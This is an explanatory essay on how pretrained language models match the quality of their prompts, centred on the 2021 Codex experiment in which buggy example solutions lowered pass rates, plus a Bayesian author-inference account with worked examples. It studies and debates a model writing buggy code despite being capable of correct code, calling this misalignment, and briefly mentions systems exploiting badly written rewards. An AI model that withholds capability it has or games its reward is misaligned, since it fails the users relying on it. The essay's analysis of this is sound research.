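# Pretrained models matching the quality of their prompts

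## Background: predicting text and performing well

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Developers train it to predict trillions of words of existing prose and code. After this training alone, the model tends to continue a document at about the same quality as the existing text, which is called quality matching. For example, it tends to add more mistakes to a file that already contains some. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, did better when its prompt was better.

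### Next-token prediction

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in code, things like brackets and runs of spaces. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) defines a language model in the standard way, as a function that takes a string *s* and a token *y* and returns the probability *q*(*y* | *s*) that *y* comes directly after *s*. Pretraining runs the model on real documents and computes a penalty of −log *q*(*y* | *s*) at every position, where *y* is the token that actually came next. The higher the probability the model gave that token, the smaller the penalty. The model's weights are adjusted repeatedly to lower the average penalty.

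To generate text, the software draws a token from the model's distribution, adds it to the string, and repeats. The context is everything in the string so far, including the model's own output. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 1, the software draws each token with the probability the model gives it. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest tokens, and at 0 the software always picks the likeliest one (greedy decoding). A low temperature prevents some random mistakes, but likely text is not necessarily good, and in a bad enough file the likeliest next line may well be a bad one.

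### Base models and post-training

A base model, or pretrained model, has had only this kind of training. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or an agent. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for a family of open models. Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. It is followed by a shorter "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected material, and then by some training on long documents. Post-training for the reasoning models has three steps. The model first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally goes through reinforcement learning, in which answers that pass a check earn a reward.

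The second stage is tiny by comparison. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for Olmo 3 at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining figure. (In days on the computing cluster the split is less lopsided, about 47 against 9 for the 32-billion-parameter model.)

The term "base model" has also become looser. The Olmo team deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the midtraining data, so a base model from 2025 has already been trained on a fair amount of assistant-like text. Codex is a different borderline case. OpenAI trained a general model further on public code, but with the same prediction objective, so for present purposes it behaves as a base model.

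### A corpus of mixed quality

The code in these collections comes from all kinds of programmers. For Codex, Chen and colleagues gathered Python files from 54 million public repositories and removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits. None of these filters checks whether the code works. A related model that the team trained to describe code in English produced descriptions such as "I just found this function online", which gives some idea of what was in the data.

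Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, measured how common the problem is in the Stack v2, a public training set of almost 600 million code files. They checked each file against a near-complete history of open-source software to see whether anyone had later changed it. They found later changes to 17% of the files, and 17% of those changed files had received a bug fix. About 3% of the collection therefore has bugs with a published repair, not counting bugs nobody has noticed. The smaller, cleaned version still held files with 6,947 publicly catalogued security flaws. The method is rough because it identifies fixes by keywords like "fix" or "bug" in programmers' notes on their changes, and 3 of the 20 notes the researchers checked by hand were not clearly fixes. Still, a better method seems unlikely to show that the corpus is clean.

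*Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) attributes poor code partly to inexperience, but also to deadlines and to experienced developers who knowingly leave it alone because it still runs.

Suppose that after a certain kind of opening, 30% of the files in the training corpus go on to contain a particular bug. If a model gives the bug a probability of 30%, its average training penalty at that point is 0.61. If it sticks to expert practice and gives the bug 1%, the average penalty is 1.39, more than twice as high. Training therefore pushes the model towards 30%, because the penalty depends on what people wrote, not on whether it worked. Developers can change the mixture of documents, as the Olmo team did by repeating higher-quality ones more often. That changes the 30% to some other number, but it doesn't generally train the model to write like an expert when the file's author is careless.

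### Scoring code by running it

Quality is hard to measure in prose. Chen and colleagues had to grade 1,640 English descriptions of code by hand. Researchers usually test on code because a computer can run it and check the result.

Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 Python problems. Each gives the model the first line of a function and a docstring, a short description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and an isolated environment runs it against tests the model has not seen, an average of 7.7 per problem. An answer counts as correct only if it passes every test. The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, and therefore the training data, already contained solutions to most existing problems. They also tested whether comparing the model's text with a reference solution could replace running the code, but the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped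 heavily on a standard similarity measure.

The headline number is pass@1, the share of problems for which a single generated program passes all the tests. More generally, pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* programs passes. To estimate it, the team generated *n* = 200 programs per problem, counted the *c* that passed, and averaged this over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

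The fraction on the right is the chance that *k* programs picked at random from the 200 all fail. With *k* = 1, the formula reduces to *c*/*n*. If 20 of the 200 pass, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 66%.

Codex solved 28.8% of the problems when it wrote one program for each and 70.2% when it wrote a hundred. The best temperature for one mid-sized version was 0.2 for a single try and 0.8 for a hundred, since a higher temperature makes the programs more varied and near-copies of one answer add little.

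HumanEval is an old benchmark with only a handful of tests per problem, so some wrong programs pass. A stricter version, HumanEval+, therefore adds roughly 764 tests per problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). The best models also have little room left to improve on HumanEval. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, puts their scores at 95% or above and attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the benchmark. A study of quality matching compares one model with itself in two contexts, so it doesn't need a hard test, but the model's score must be able to rise or fall. This is still possible for base models. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model gets 65.8% on HumanEval, while its post-trained descendant gets 91.5% on HumanEval+. Neither version measures every kind of quality, since a program can pass all the tests and still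 be insecure or unreadable.

### Knowledge, capability and performance

Here is an invented example. A base model receives the top part of a file, down to the line that begins `median`, and writes the rest. In the first file the existing code is tidy:

```python
def mean(values):
    """Return the mean. Raise ValueError if values is empty."""
    if not values:
        raise ValueError("values is empty")
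    return sum(values) / len(values)

def median(values):
    if not values:
        raise ValueError("values is empty")
    ordered = sorted(values)
    mid = len(ordered) // 2
    if len(ordered) % 2:
        return ordered[mid]
    return (ordered[mid - 1] + ordered[mid]) / 2
```

In the second file it is sloppy, and the loop skips the first number:

```python
def mean(l):
    t = 0
    for i in range(1, len(l)):
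        t += l[i]
    return t / len(l)

def median(l):
    l.sort()
    return l[len(l) // 2]
```

The second `median` is wrong for any list of even length whose two middle numbers differ. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, it returns 3 instead of 2.5.

Performance is what the model does in the context at hand, and in the second file it performs badly. Capability is what somebody can get the model to do with a better prompt or a little training. The first file shows that the model can write a correct median, since the weights are the same in both cases. Knowledge here means information carried by the model's internal activations, whether or not it reaches the output. The first file doesn't show whether anything inside the model distinguishes a right version from a wrong one as it writes the second `median`, because the tidy prompt may set off a computation that never happens in the sloppy file.

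Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the difference with two students, one who passes an exam by cheating and one who knows the material but fails from nerves. It argues that people who test language models watch for success without competence but overlook failure despite competence. Base models are especially prone to such failures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a base model may be unable to answer in the format a test requires and still assign the right answer the higher probability.

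Two terms are not quite enough for models, however, because researchers disagree about where to locate competence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) places it in the probabilities that a model assigns to strings. *Inside-Out* (2025) treats those probabilities as outward behaviour and looks for knowledge in the intermediate computations. Scoring answers from these computations revealed more factual knowledge than any outward measure in all three models tested, by 40% on average. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) followed models' verdicts from the internal state to the final answer and found that the loss happens at the last step, so calling the knowledge "hidden" somewhat overstates the case.

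Chen and colleagues call a model capable of a task if prompting, or fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, can bring out the behaviour, so long as the method draws on something already there. A capability that does not show in a given context is latent, and elicitation is any method of getting the model to show it. A language model gives almost every string some probability above zero, so it can write anything in a sense too broad to be useful. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore count only what a model produces within a realistic number of attempts. Some behaviours appear reliably, some are rare on a single try but appear with repeated sampling, and some require a series of improbable steps that ordinary sampling hardly ever completes.

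A model may fail many problems on its first attempt that it can solve within several. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that EngGPT2, an Italian model, solves 45.2% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 92.0% with eight.

It also helps to explain how a short post-training stage can change so much. Li and Liu write the ideal result of reward training as

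$$q^*(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *p*₀ is the base model's probability of giving response *y* to prompt *x*, *R* is the reward, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. One of the HumanEval problems that Chen and colleagues print is so hard for Codex that only one program in 200 passes. Give correct programs a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, set β to 0.1, and the formula lifts that success rate from 0.5% to 99%. A response that started at zero would stay at zero.

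Real training is messier than the formula, but the evidence partly fits it. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes earlier results in which models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models clearly on the first attempt, and the lead often vanished once both had enough attempts. On longer software jobs, *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) found that base models already have several parts of the routine of editing, testing and recovering from errors, and carry them out less dependably. (The base and post-trained models ran under different set-ups, so the comparison is only descriptive.)

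Repeated sampling shows that good answers are in a model's distribution, but someone still has to pick them out. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample. With a hundred samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when the programs were selected using the benchmark's tests, but 44.5% when they were selected by highest average log-probability per token. Without tests, users can't get most of that improvement, so it matters whether a different context can make the model produce a correct program on the first try.

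Two questions about quality matching remain. What does it reveal about ability that a model has but doesn't use when it continues poor work? And how much of that ability does a better context recover, whether it adds good examples, an instruction or a label marking the text as high quality? The answers matter to anyone who hopes to get expert work from a predictive model by conditioning, as Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) do in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Conditioning means choosing the context so that the model predicts the text you want. It delivers only as much skill as the chosen context brings out.

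## The Codex experiment: buggy examples produce buggier code

In the same 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues tested whether Codex matches the quality of its prompt. They put a few solved problems before each new one and counted how often Codex solved the new problem. It solved fewer when the example solutions contained small bugs than when they were correct. The team was looking for faults that would persist or grow as models became more capable, and concluded that this was one.

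OpenAI replaced the original Codex models long ago. The largest had 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. "Codex" is now the name of the company's software engineering agent, as IBM's *What is HumanEval?* explains. OpenAI has also moved on to other coding tests, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in one of them, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. The experiment is still worth knowing in detail because its design is simple and the researchers spelled out what they thought it proved.

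### The prompts

The team used a version of HumanEval with 158 problems, six fewer than the published one. They took the first 30 in alphabetical order of function name and wrote an extra solution to each, with a subtle bug in it. They then gave Codex each of the 158 problems preceded by three other problems with correct solutions, by three with buggy solutions, or by nothing. They drew these examples at random from the 30, always leaving out the problem Codex had to solve.

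One of the printed prompts includes a function called `anti_shuffle`, which should sort the letters within each word of a sentence and leave the words where they are. The buggy version, without its docstring, is this:

```python
def anti_shuffle(s):
    return " ".join(["".join(sorted(list(s))) for i in s.split(" ")])
```

The only mistake is the `s` in `list(s)`, which should be an `i`. The function works on a single word, but given two words, it sorts the whole sentence and returns the result twice. Another function in the same prompt is supposed to list the planets between two given planets, but it works only if the first is nearer the sun.

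In some prompts, the team also put the instruction "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs" in a comment just before the new problem. The temperature was 0.2 throughout.

The best thing about the design is that the bugs are all in *other* problems. In the printed prompt, the new problem is to count the changes that would turn a list into a palindrome. Codex starts with an empty function body and can fill it correctly without repairing the faulty sorting function further up the file. The buggy examples leave the task the same and only change what kind of file it seems to belong to. By contrast, *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) puts the bug in the unfinished function itself, where the model has to undo it or work around it, so a failure may just mean that the task has become harder.

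### The results

Codex solved fewer problems after buggy examples than after correct ones. The instruction to write correct code helped a little but didn't close the gap, which was wider for larger models. Chen and colleagues plot these results as curves without giving values in the text, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones. An ordinary HumanEval score comes from a prompt without examples, so it understates what the model can do. The researchers had expected something like this, reasoning that a model that matches its training data would sometimes introduce flaws even after fairly good input, because fairly good files contain flaws too.

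Three correct solutions show Codex that the file is of high quality, but they also show it the format, which is a docstring followed by one short, self-contained function. Some of the improvement over an empty context may come from the format alone. Buggy examples have the same format, so a difference between buggy and correct examples is better evidence about the effect of quality.

Larger models may show a wider gap between their scores with correct and buggy examples, but this doesn't by itself show that they are more sensitive to bugs in the context, because smaller models have fewer correct answers to lose. In the ordinary test, Chen and colleagues report a first-try score of 2.0% for their smallest Codex model, with 12 million parameters, and 28.8% for the largest. The smallest model therefore can't lose more than two percentage points. If buggy examples made every model lose a quarter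 of its correct answers, the gap would be 0.5 points for the smallest model and 7.2 points for the largest. Larger models may well be more sensitive, but testing that requires comparing the share of correct answers that each model loses.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which bigger models do worse, points out that larger Codex models still wrote more correct code overall than smaller ones, even after buggy examples. But after those examples, the larger models fell further short of their own best performance. *Inverse Scaling* classifies the result as "unwanted imitation", meaning that the model reproduces a feature of its training data that the user doesn't want.

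Based on this trend, Chen and colleagues warned that the problem would probably persist, and might get worse, with more data, more parameters and longer training. They were extrapolating from small models without post-training. The paper also lists possible remedies, such as training on human feedback or labelling the training data by quality, and developers have since made post-training routine. The 2021 curves are poor evidence about a current assistant, which differs from Codex in much more than size.

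Chen and colleagues warned that code which looks right but isn't could particularly affect novice programmers. Quality matching would make this worse, because novices' files are more likely to contain mistakes and novices are less likely to notice mistakes in the suggested code.

### Misalignment and incompetence

The Codex experiment was meant to separate two reasons why a model might write bad code. The paper calls a model incompetent if it can't write better code, and misaligned if it can but still doesn't do what the user wants. The distinction mattered to the researchers because incompetence should diminish as models become more capable, whereas misalignment could get worse.

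To make this testable, they gave conditions that are enough to show misalignment. Call the output that the user would prefer A, and the output that the model actually gives B. The model is misaligned if

- it is capable of giving A instead, and
- it is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

The second condition keeps the model from being judged unfairly. A teacher might ask for a broken function as an exercise for students, while a programmer might ask for a working one. A model that can't tell these requests apart will give one of them the wrong code, but because it lacks understanding, which is a form of incompetence.

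"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" uses Codex's results after correct examples to show that it could write correct code, since the paper's definition of capability includes any ability that prompting can bring out. The prompt also instructed Codex to write correct code. The paper assumes that the model could easily be fine-tuned to detect this instruction, and infers that Codex could tell when a user did not want bugs. Codex still wrote more bugs after buggy examples, so the paper concludes that it was misaligned.

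The definition also allows capability to be shown indirectly. If a model can do task Y, and has to do X to solve Y, then it is capable of X. For example, a model that adds three-digit numbers presumably has to add single digits. Beth Barnes, one of the co-authors, restated the definition in *Call for research on evaluating alignment* (2021), where a commenter objected that someone who sees only a model's inputs and outputs can't know that it needs X. The model might solve Y by a route that contains enough information to work out X without ever doing X as a separate step. The reply accepted that the clause depends on assumptions about the model's inner workings. It added that part of a model might use knowledge to make plans while the part that produces text has no access to it, so that no prompt or fine-tuning would bring it out. None of this affects the Codex result, because there a better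 prompt demonstrated the capability.

Another objection in the same discussion is that users want more than one thing. All else being equal, programmers prefer working code to buggy code, but they also want it to be short, clear and easy to change, so a model that does badly on one of these counts may still be balancing them reasonably. The commenter thought the Codex example would probably meet this stricter standard, which seems right. As far as anyone knows, the correct examples didn't make Codex give up working code for some other benefit, and it is hard to see how an off-by-one error would make code better in any respect.

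Barnes hoped that others would repeat the experiment outside programming, for instance by comparing a model's accuracy on a trivia question after common misconceptions with its accuracy after correct answers. *More detailed proposal for measuring alignment* later proposed turning the idea into a metric of how often a model behaves in a misaligned way, which AI companies could track over time. It warns that a good score would be neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding dangerous misalignment. Later work also found models failing to do something they were capable of. In *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), code models could give the fix a higher probability than the bug by one measure, but they still tended to write the bug.

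### Could Codex tell what the user wanted?

The assumption about the instruction is the weakest step in the argument, because Chen and colleagues state it without testing it. Taken literally, the assumption is almost certainly true. The instruction is a fixed line of text that a keyword search could find, so a fine-tuned language model could probably find it too.

But the definition requires more than detecting a line of text. The model must be able to distinguish users who want correct code from users who want buggy code, and every imaginary user in the experiment wants correct code. A model fine-tuned to flag the comment might learn only to check for a certain string, and so pass the test without understanding what the comment means. Fine-tuning could also add the ability to detect the instruction, when the aim is to reveal an ability the model already had. One commenter on Barnes's post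 concedes that there is no precise criterion for how little fine-tuning counts as revealing an existing ability.

The experiment itself provides somewhat better evidence. Codex improved a little when the instruction was present, so the comment had some influence in the right direction. A control, such as an irrelevant comment of the same length, would make this more convincing by testing whether any interruption between the bad examples and the new problem helps. Even then, a small improvement could mean either that Codex registers the request fully but its predictions still mostly follow the buggy examples, or that it barely registers the request. Only the first explanation fits the paper's conclusion neatly.

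The collection that the team released, OpenAI's *code-align-evals-data* (2021), includes two sets of tasks that could have provided a more direct test. In one set, the model has to follow an instruction to write particular code, and automatic checks determine whether it did. In the other, the model is shown a function with one bug and has to print the faulty line. The appendix on alignment gives no results for either set. Good scores on the instruction tasks would have made it more credible that Codex could act on a plain request, and good scores on the bug-finding tasks would have shown that it could recognise this sort of mistake when asked.

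The results show that Codex was sensitive to the bugs in some way. The buggy solutions look much like correct ones, often differing by a character or a missing case, and the bugs could not have lowered the score unless something in the model's computation responded to that difference. It is harder to say whether Codex processed the bugs as *mistakes* or only as code that looked slightly unusual.

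### Imitation or confusion

The result might have little to do with imitation if the buggy examples were simply unusual input for Codex. Machine learning models often do badly on input unlike anything in their training data. Buggy examples might impair Codex in the same way a garbled prompt would, leaving it unable to write good code in that situation. Chen and colleagues raise this objection themselves and call it probably the most important subtlety in interpreting the experiment.

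The team replies that the bugs are not unusual. GitHub has plenty of poor code, and they wrote the kinds of bugs they would expect to be common there, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos. They intended the code to compile, and often to run without an error message, but to give a wrong answer. Jahanshahi and Mockus's count of repaired bugs in the Stack v2 supports the general point that buggy code is common.

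The reply is reasonable but doesn't quite settle the matter. One of the three buggy functions in the printed prompt ends with the line `return x if is_prime(x)`. Python rejects this line because an expression of that form needs an `else`, so the code doesn't compile and the bug isn't subtle. A common kind of bug can also appear in an uncommon setting. The prompts contain carefully written docstrings with sample inputs and outputs, followed by functions that in some cases fail those samples. For example, the planet function's docstring gives Venus as the answer for Earth and Mercury, but the function returns nothing. Three such cases in a row may be rarer on GitHub than three files with an off-by-one error.

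The widening gap is some evidence against confusion, since one might expect larger models to cope better with odd input. But the gap could also widen because larger models have more correct answers to lose. A better check would use examples that are correct but look strange, with peculiar variable names or layout. If those hurt performance as much as the bugs did, confusion would be the more likely explanation. It would also help to examine the failed answers, because a near miss and a page of nonsense count the same in a pass rate. If the model is imitating the bugs, its failures should be plausible functions with small errors. OpenAI's collection has a separate folder for robustness tasks, so the team was clearly aware of the distinction between confusion and imitation.

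The word "capable" is also ambiguous here. If the task is to solve the palindrome problem, Codex's results after correct examples are good evidence of capability, because the definition allows any prompt. If the task is to solve the palindrome problem *after three buggy examples*, those results can't show that Codex is capable of it, because replacing the examples changes the task. "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" uses the first meaning when it argues that Codex could have done better, and the second when it raises the concern about confusion. Under the first meaning, even a confused model counts as capable, which makes misalignment rather easy to prove. Under the second, the only direct evidence of capability is the small improvement from the instruction.

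Imitation is still the more plausible explanation, because the training objective rewards it and most of these bugs are ordinary. But the experiment provides stronger evidence that the context lowered the quality of the output than it does for any explanation of why.

### A model that isn't trying to help

Chen and colleagues thought it unclear whether a model like Codex has intentions at all, and they put words such as "chooses" and "trying" in quotation marks. They suggested that Codex is better described as "trying" to continue the prompt than as "trying" to be helpful.

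Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, discussed the experiment in his *Alignment Newsletter* soon after the paper came out. He liked it because it seemed to capture the fear that much more dangerous systems will "know" how to do what we want but "simply won't be 'motivated' to actually do it". He also guessed that larger models are better at picking up the correlation between earlier bugs and later ones.

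A commenter called Adam objected that this interpretation attributes too much to the model. Adam argued that GPT-3, the general language model that Codex grew out of, works more like a simulator of the processes that produce text than like an agent with aims. Adam thought it would be odd to call it misalignment when such a model continues buggy code with more bugs, because that is the intended behaviour. Adam added that people who are good at getting results from GPT-3 have learned to expect it to continue their prompts, not to work out what they mean.

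Shah answered that he hadn't attributed any aim to Codex. He had written that it isn't motivated to help, which doesn't imply that it is motivated to do something else. Words like "know" and "capable" don't imply an agent either, since people say without confusion that Google Maps knows about traffic. For Shah, the intended behaviour was solving the user's problem. He compared Codex with systems that learn to exploit a badly written reward. Those systems also do exactly what their training rewarded, but researchers still call them misaligned.

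Adam replied that those cases usually involve a surprising trick, while anybody who knew how Codex works would expect it to continue buggy code with buggy code. Shah didn't think surprise was relevant, since an extremely capable machine whose only goal was making paperclips would be obviously dangerous and misaligned.

By the end, their disagreement was smaller than it had first seemed. The person who had written most of the appendix joined in to ask whether its language attributed too much agency to the model. Adam thought it was fine because the appendix defines its loaded terms in plain language. "Capable" means that some prompt gets the model to do the task, and "chooses" refers to what the model returns for the current prompt. Adam also came to accept "misalignment" as the right word.

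Shah's argument about the word seems stronger, since the definition refers only to what the user prefers and what the model can do. Adam's description of Codex could also be correct. A simulator of programmers and a predictor with no motive to help would both write worse code after buggy examples, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

They still differed over what to want from future models. Adam saw an advantage in a model without motives of its own, because it has no motive to do harm and a user can redirect it by changing the prompt. Shah's best guess, though he wasn't highly confident, was that a model capable enough to be dangerous should be motivated to help people. They agreed that nobody yet knew whether larger language models would be more like simulators or agents.

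## Why predicting text leads to matching its quality

Chen and colleagues expected a model like Codex to "complete confused code with confused code", even if it could write better code, because its training rewards it for predicting how a text actually continues. The usual explanation of quality matching is that a text contains clues about who wrote it. A file with several bugs probably comes from a careless programmer, whose next function is more likely to have a bug too. A model that predicts text well has to take both facts into account.

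### Inferring the author

Suppose the training documents come from several kinds of authors, and call a kind *a*. The probability of the next piece of text is then

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_a p(\text{next} \mid a, \text{context})\; p(a \mid \text{context})$$

The last factor is the probability that an author of kind *a* wrote the context. The factor before it is the probability that this author would continue with the text in question. The sum averages the authors' likely continuations, giving more weight to the authors who fit the context better. These weights follow from Bayes' rule:

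$$p(a \mid \text{context}) \propto p(\text{context} \mid a)\; p(a)$$

Here *p*(*a*) is the share of documents by authors of kind *a*, and *p*(context | *a*) is the probability that such an author would write this context.

A model learns to use clues about who wrote a text without anyone labeling the authors in the training data, because ignoring those clues raises its training loss.

The formula has no term for what the user wants. The model uses its skill to predict what this author would write, including any mistakes. The pseudonymous writer janus, who popularised the description of language models as simulators, generalised this point in the "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a predictive model can simulate agents with any aims and at any level of competence up to a limit set by the model's own power. Hubinger and colleagues think the thesis is basically right. A better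 model may therefore predict poor writing more accurately, just as a good teacher can often tell which mistakes a pupil is about to make.

### A worked example

Suppose careful authors write 80% of files and put a bug in 5% of their functions. Careless authors write the other 20% and put a bug in 50% of theirs. Assume that bugs occur independently across each author's functions. Before the predictor has seen any code, it assigns a probability of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 14% to a function having a bug.

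Now suppose the first function has a bug. The probability that the author is careful and writes a buggy function is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and the probability that the author is careless and writes one is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The author is therefore careless with probability 0.10/0.14, or about 71%, and the predicted bug rate for the next function rises to 37%. A model that kept predicting 14% would have an average training penalty of 0.83, compared with 0.66 for one that predicted 37%.

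The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Context | Probability that the author is careless | Predicted bug rate |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier functions | 20% | 14% |
| Three correct functions | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| One buggy function | 71% | 37% |
| Three buggy functions | 99.6% | 49.8% |
| Three buggy functions, then "write correct code" | 98.8% | 49.5% |

Each buggy function multiplies the odds that the author is careless by ten, because careless authors write bugs ten times as often as careful ones. A correct function only cuts those odds roughly in half, because careless authors still get half their functions right. It takes about four correct functions to offset one buggy function.

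The last row assumes that careful authors are three times as likely as careless ones to write the comment "write correct code". The comment triples the odds that the author is careful, but the bugs have already cut those odds by a factor of a thousand, so it barely helps. To get back to 14%, careful authors would have to be a thousand times as likely to write it. The predictor treats the comment as one more clue about the author, not as an order, which would explain why a similar instruction helped Codex only a little. The example may be too pessimistic, though, since even a careless programmer might take more care after writing such a comment. In the formula, that would change *p*(next | *a*, context) directly.

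No context can bring this predictor's bug rate below 5%, because no author in the mixture does better than that. Adding a few experts has a limited effect, because careful authors also write correct code nearly always, which makes correct code weak evidence of expertise. If one author in 10,000 had a bug rate of 0.1%, the predictor would need about 180 correct functions in a row before it assigned a higher probability to an expert than to an ordinary careful author.

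The percentages are the predictor's probabilities, and they equal the share of bugs in its output only at temperature 1. The Codex experiment used a temperature of 0.2. If a bug depended on a single token, that setting would almost eliminate the bug after three correct functions but leave its rate at 49% after three buggy ones. Low temperatures could therefore make quality matching more visible, though the effect would be less clear-cut for real bugs, which usually depend on more than one token.

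### Models trained on artificial text

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used the same reasoning to explain in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. For example, after "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3's most likely continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish". In their account, each training document has a hidden "concept" throughout, such as the usual pattern of a short biography. A model learns to infer the concept because this helps it predict the rest of the document, and it can then infer the concept that the examples in a prompt share. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits them with the first Bayesian account of in-context learning.

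Their formula for the prediction is the one above with concepts in place of authors. They compare each concept θ with the concept θ* that really produced the prompt. After *n* examples, the weight of θ relative to θ* has changed by a factor of

$$\exp(n \cdot r_n(\theta)), \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}$$

If *r* settles at a negative number, the weight of the wrong concept shrinks exponentially. In the worked example, if a careless author wrote a series of buggy functions, *r* for the careful author is −log 10, or about −2.3.

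The difficult part of the proof is that prompts don't look like training documents. A real biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the inference still works with enough examples, as long as each example reveals more about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples obscure. The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly and that the training data included the prompt's concept.

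They also tested the idea on about 10 million tokens of artificial text. The text came from five concepts, each a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unobserved states and produces tokens as it goes. Small networks trained on this text got better at the task as the prompts included more and longer examples. Extra examples didn't help networks trained on only one concept or on random sequences, or networks trained on all five concepts but prompted with new ones. In-context learning seems to need training documents that differ from one another but are each consistent throughout. Public code is probably like this, since one person often writes a whole file.

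Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, applied the idea to authors. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of people. Some believe one set of claims, some believe another, and the rest believe both, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one unnamed author. He generated 10,000 such articles, each ten statements long, and trained a small network to predict them.

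The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but the network's articles were mostly as consistent as those of individual authors. About 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the type who believes everything. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average for the first type, 89% of what it wrote fitted that type. Although the network was trained only to predict the next token, it had learned to infer the author type and use it when writing.

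These artificial authors don't differ in skill the way programmers do, so going from hidden beliefs to hidden carelessness takes an extra inference. The inference is small, because carelessness also runs through a whole document and helps predict what comes next.

### Why larger models could show a larger gap

The worked example assumes that the predictor detects every bug. Suppose a weaker model detects 60% of buggy functions and misclassifies 40% of correct functions as buggy, but its inference is otherwise perfect. Its predicted bug rate would average 15.4% after three buggy functions and 13.8% after three correct ones. That gap is under 2 percentage points, compared with 43 for a model that detects every bug. The model that detects every bug writes worse code in a bad file because it predicts text more accurately.

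The worked example leaves out failures on problems that are too hard for the model. A larger model can solve more problems and is also better at telling when the author wouldn't have solved them. If both abilities improve together, the model's scores rise in every context, as they did for Codex, but they rise most after good examples.

Xie and colleagues found some evidence that size helps with the inference itself. In one comparison, networks with 12 and 16 layers predicted ordinary text equally well, but the larger one was more accurate at inferring the task from examples (85% against 81%). The margins of error overlap, however, and both networks scored about 98% on the version of the data with the largest vocabulary. Better detection of cues could in theory produce a widening gap by itself, but it's far from certain that it produced the one in Codex.

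### How well the account fits real models

Andreas also collected evidence from models trained on real text. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single neuron still indicated whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and setting that neuron to a fixed high or low value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

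A test of truthfulness comes closer to quality matching. Lin and colleagues wrote questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were truthful. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a thoughtful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions. The model seems to answer as the apparent author would, as the formula predicts. But the Professor Smith prompt also described a wish to be truthful, so some of the improvement may come from that request rather than from the author.

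The account also predicts how fast the change should happen. Suppose only one author in 1,000 is careless, and each bug still multiplies the odds by ten. Over five bugs, the probability that the author is careless rises from 0.1% to about 1%, 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%. It changes little at first, then rises quickly and levels off. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found such S-shaped curves when examples in the prompt pushed language models towards various personas. Adding a vector to a model's internal activations shifted the curve left or right, as if the persona had been more or less common to begin with. The study covered five kinds of persona and did not test bugs, but there is no obvious reason why careless programmers would be different.

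Other results fit less well. A Bayesian predictor's forecast shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. In the worked example, the predictor starts at 14%. It moves to 37.1% if the first function is buggy, which has a 14% chance under its forecast, and to 10.2% if the function is correct. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 14%. This is called the martingale property, and it should hold whenever the order of the examples carries no information. According to *AutoElicit* (2024), *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) provides evidence that language models violate this property and concludes that their in-context learning is not Bayesian.

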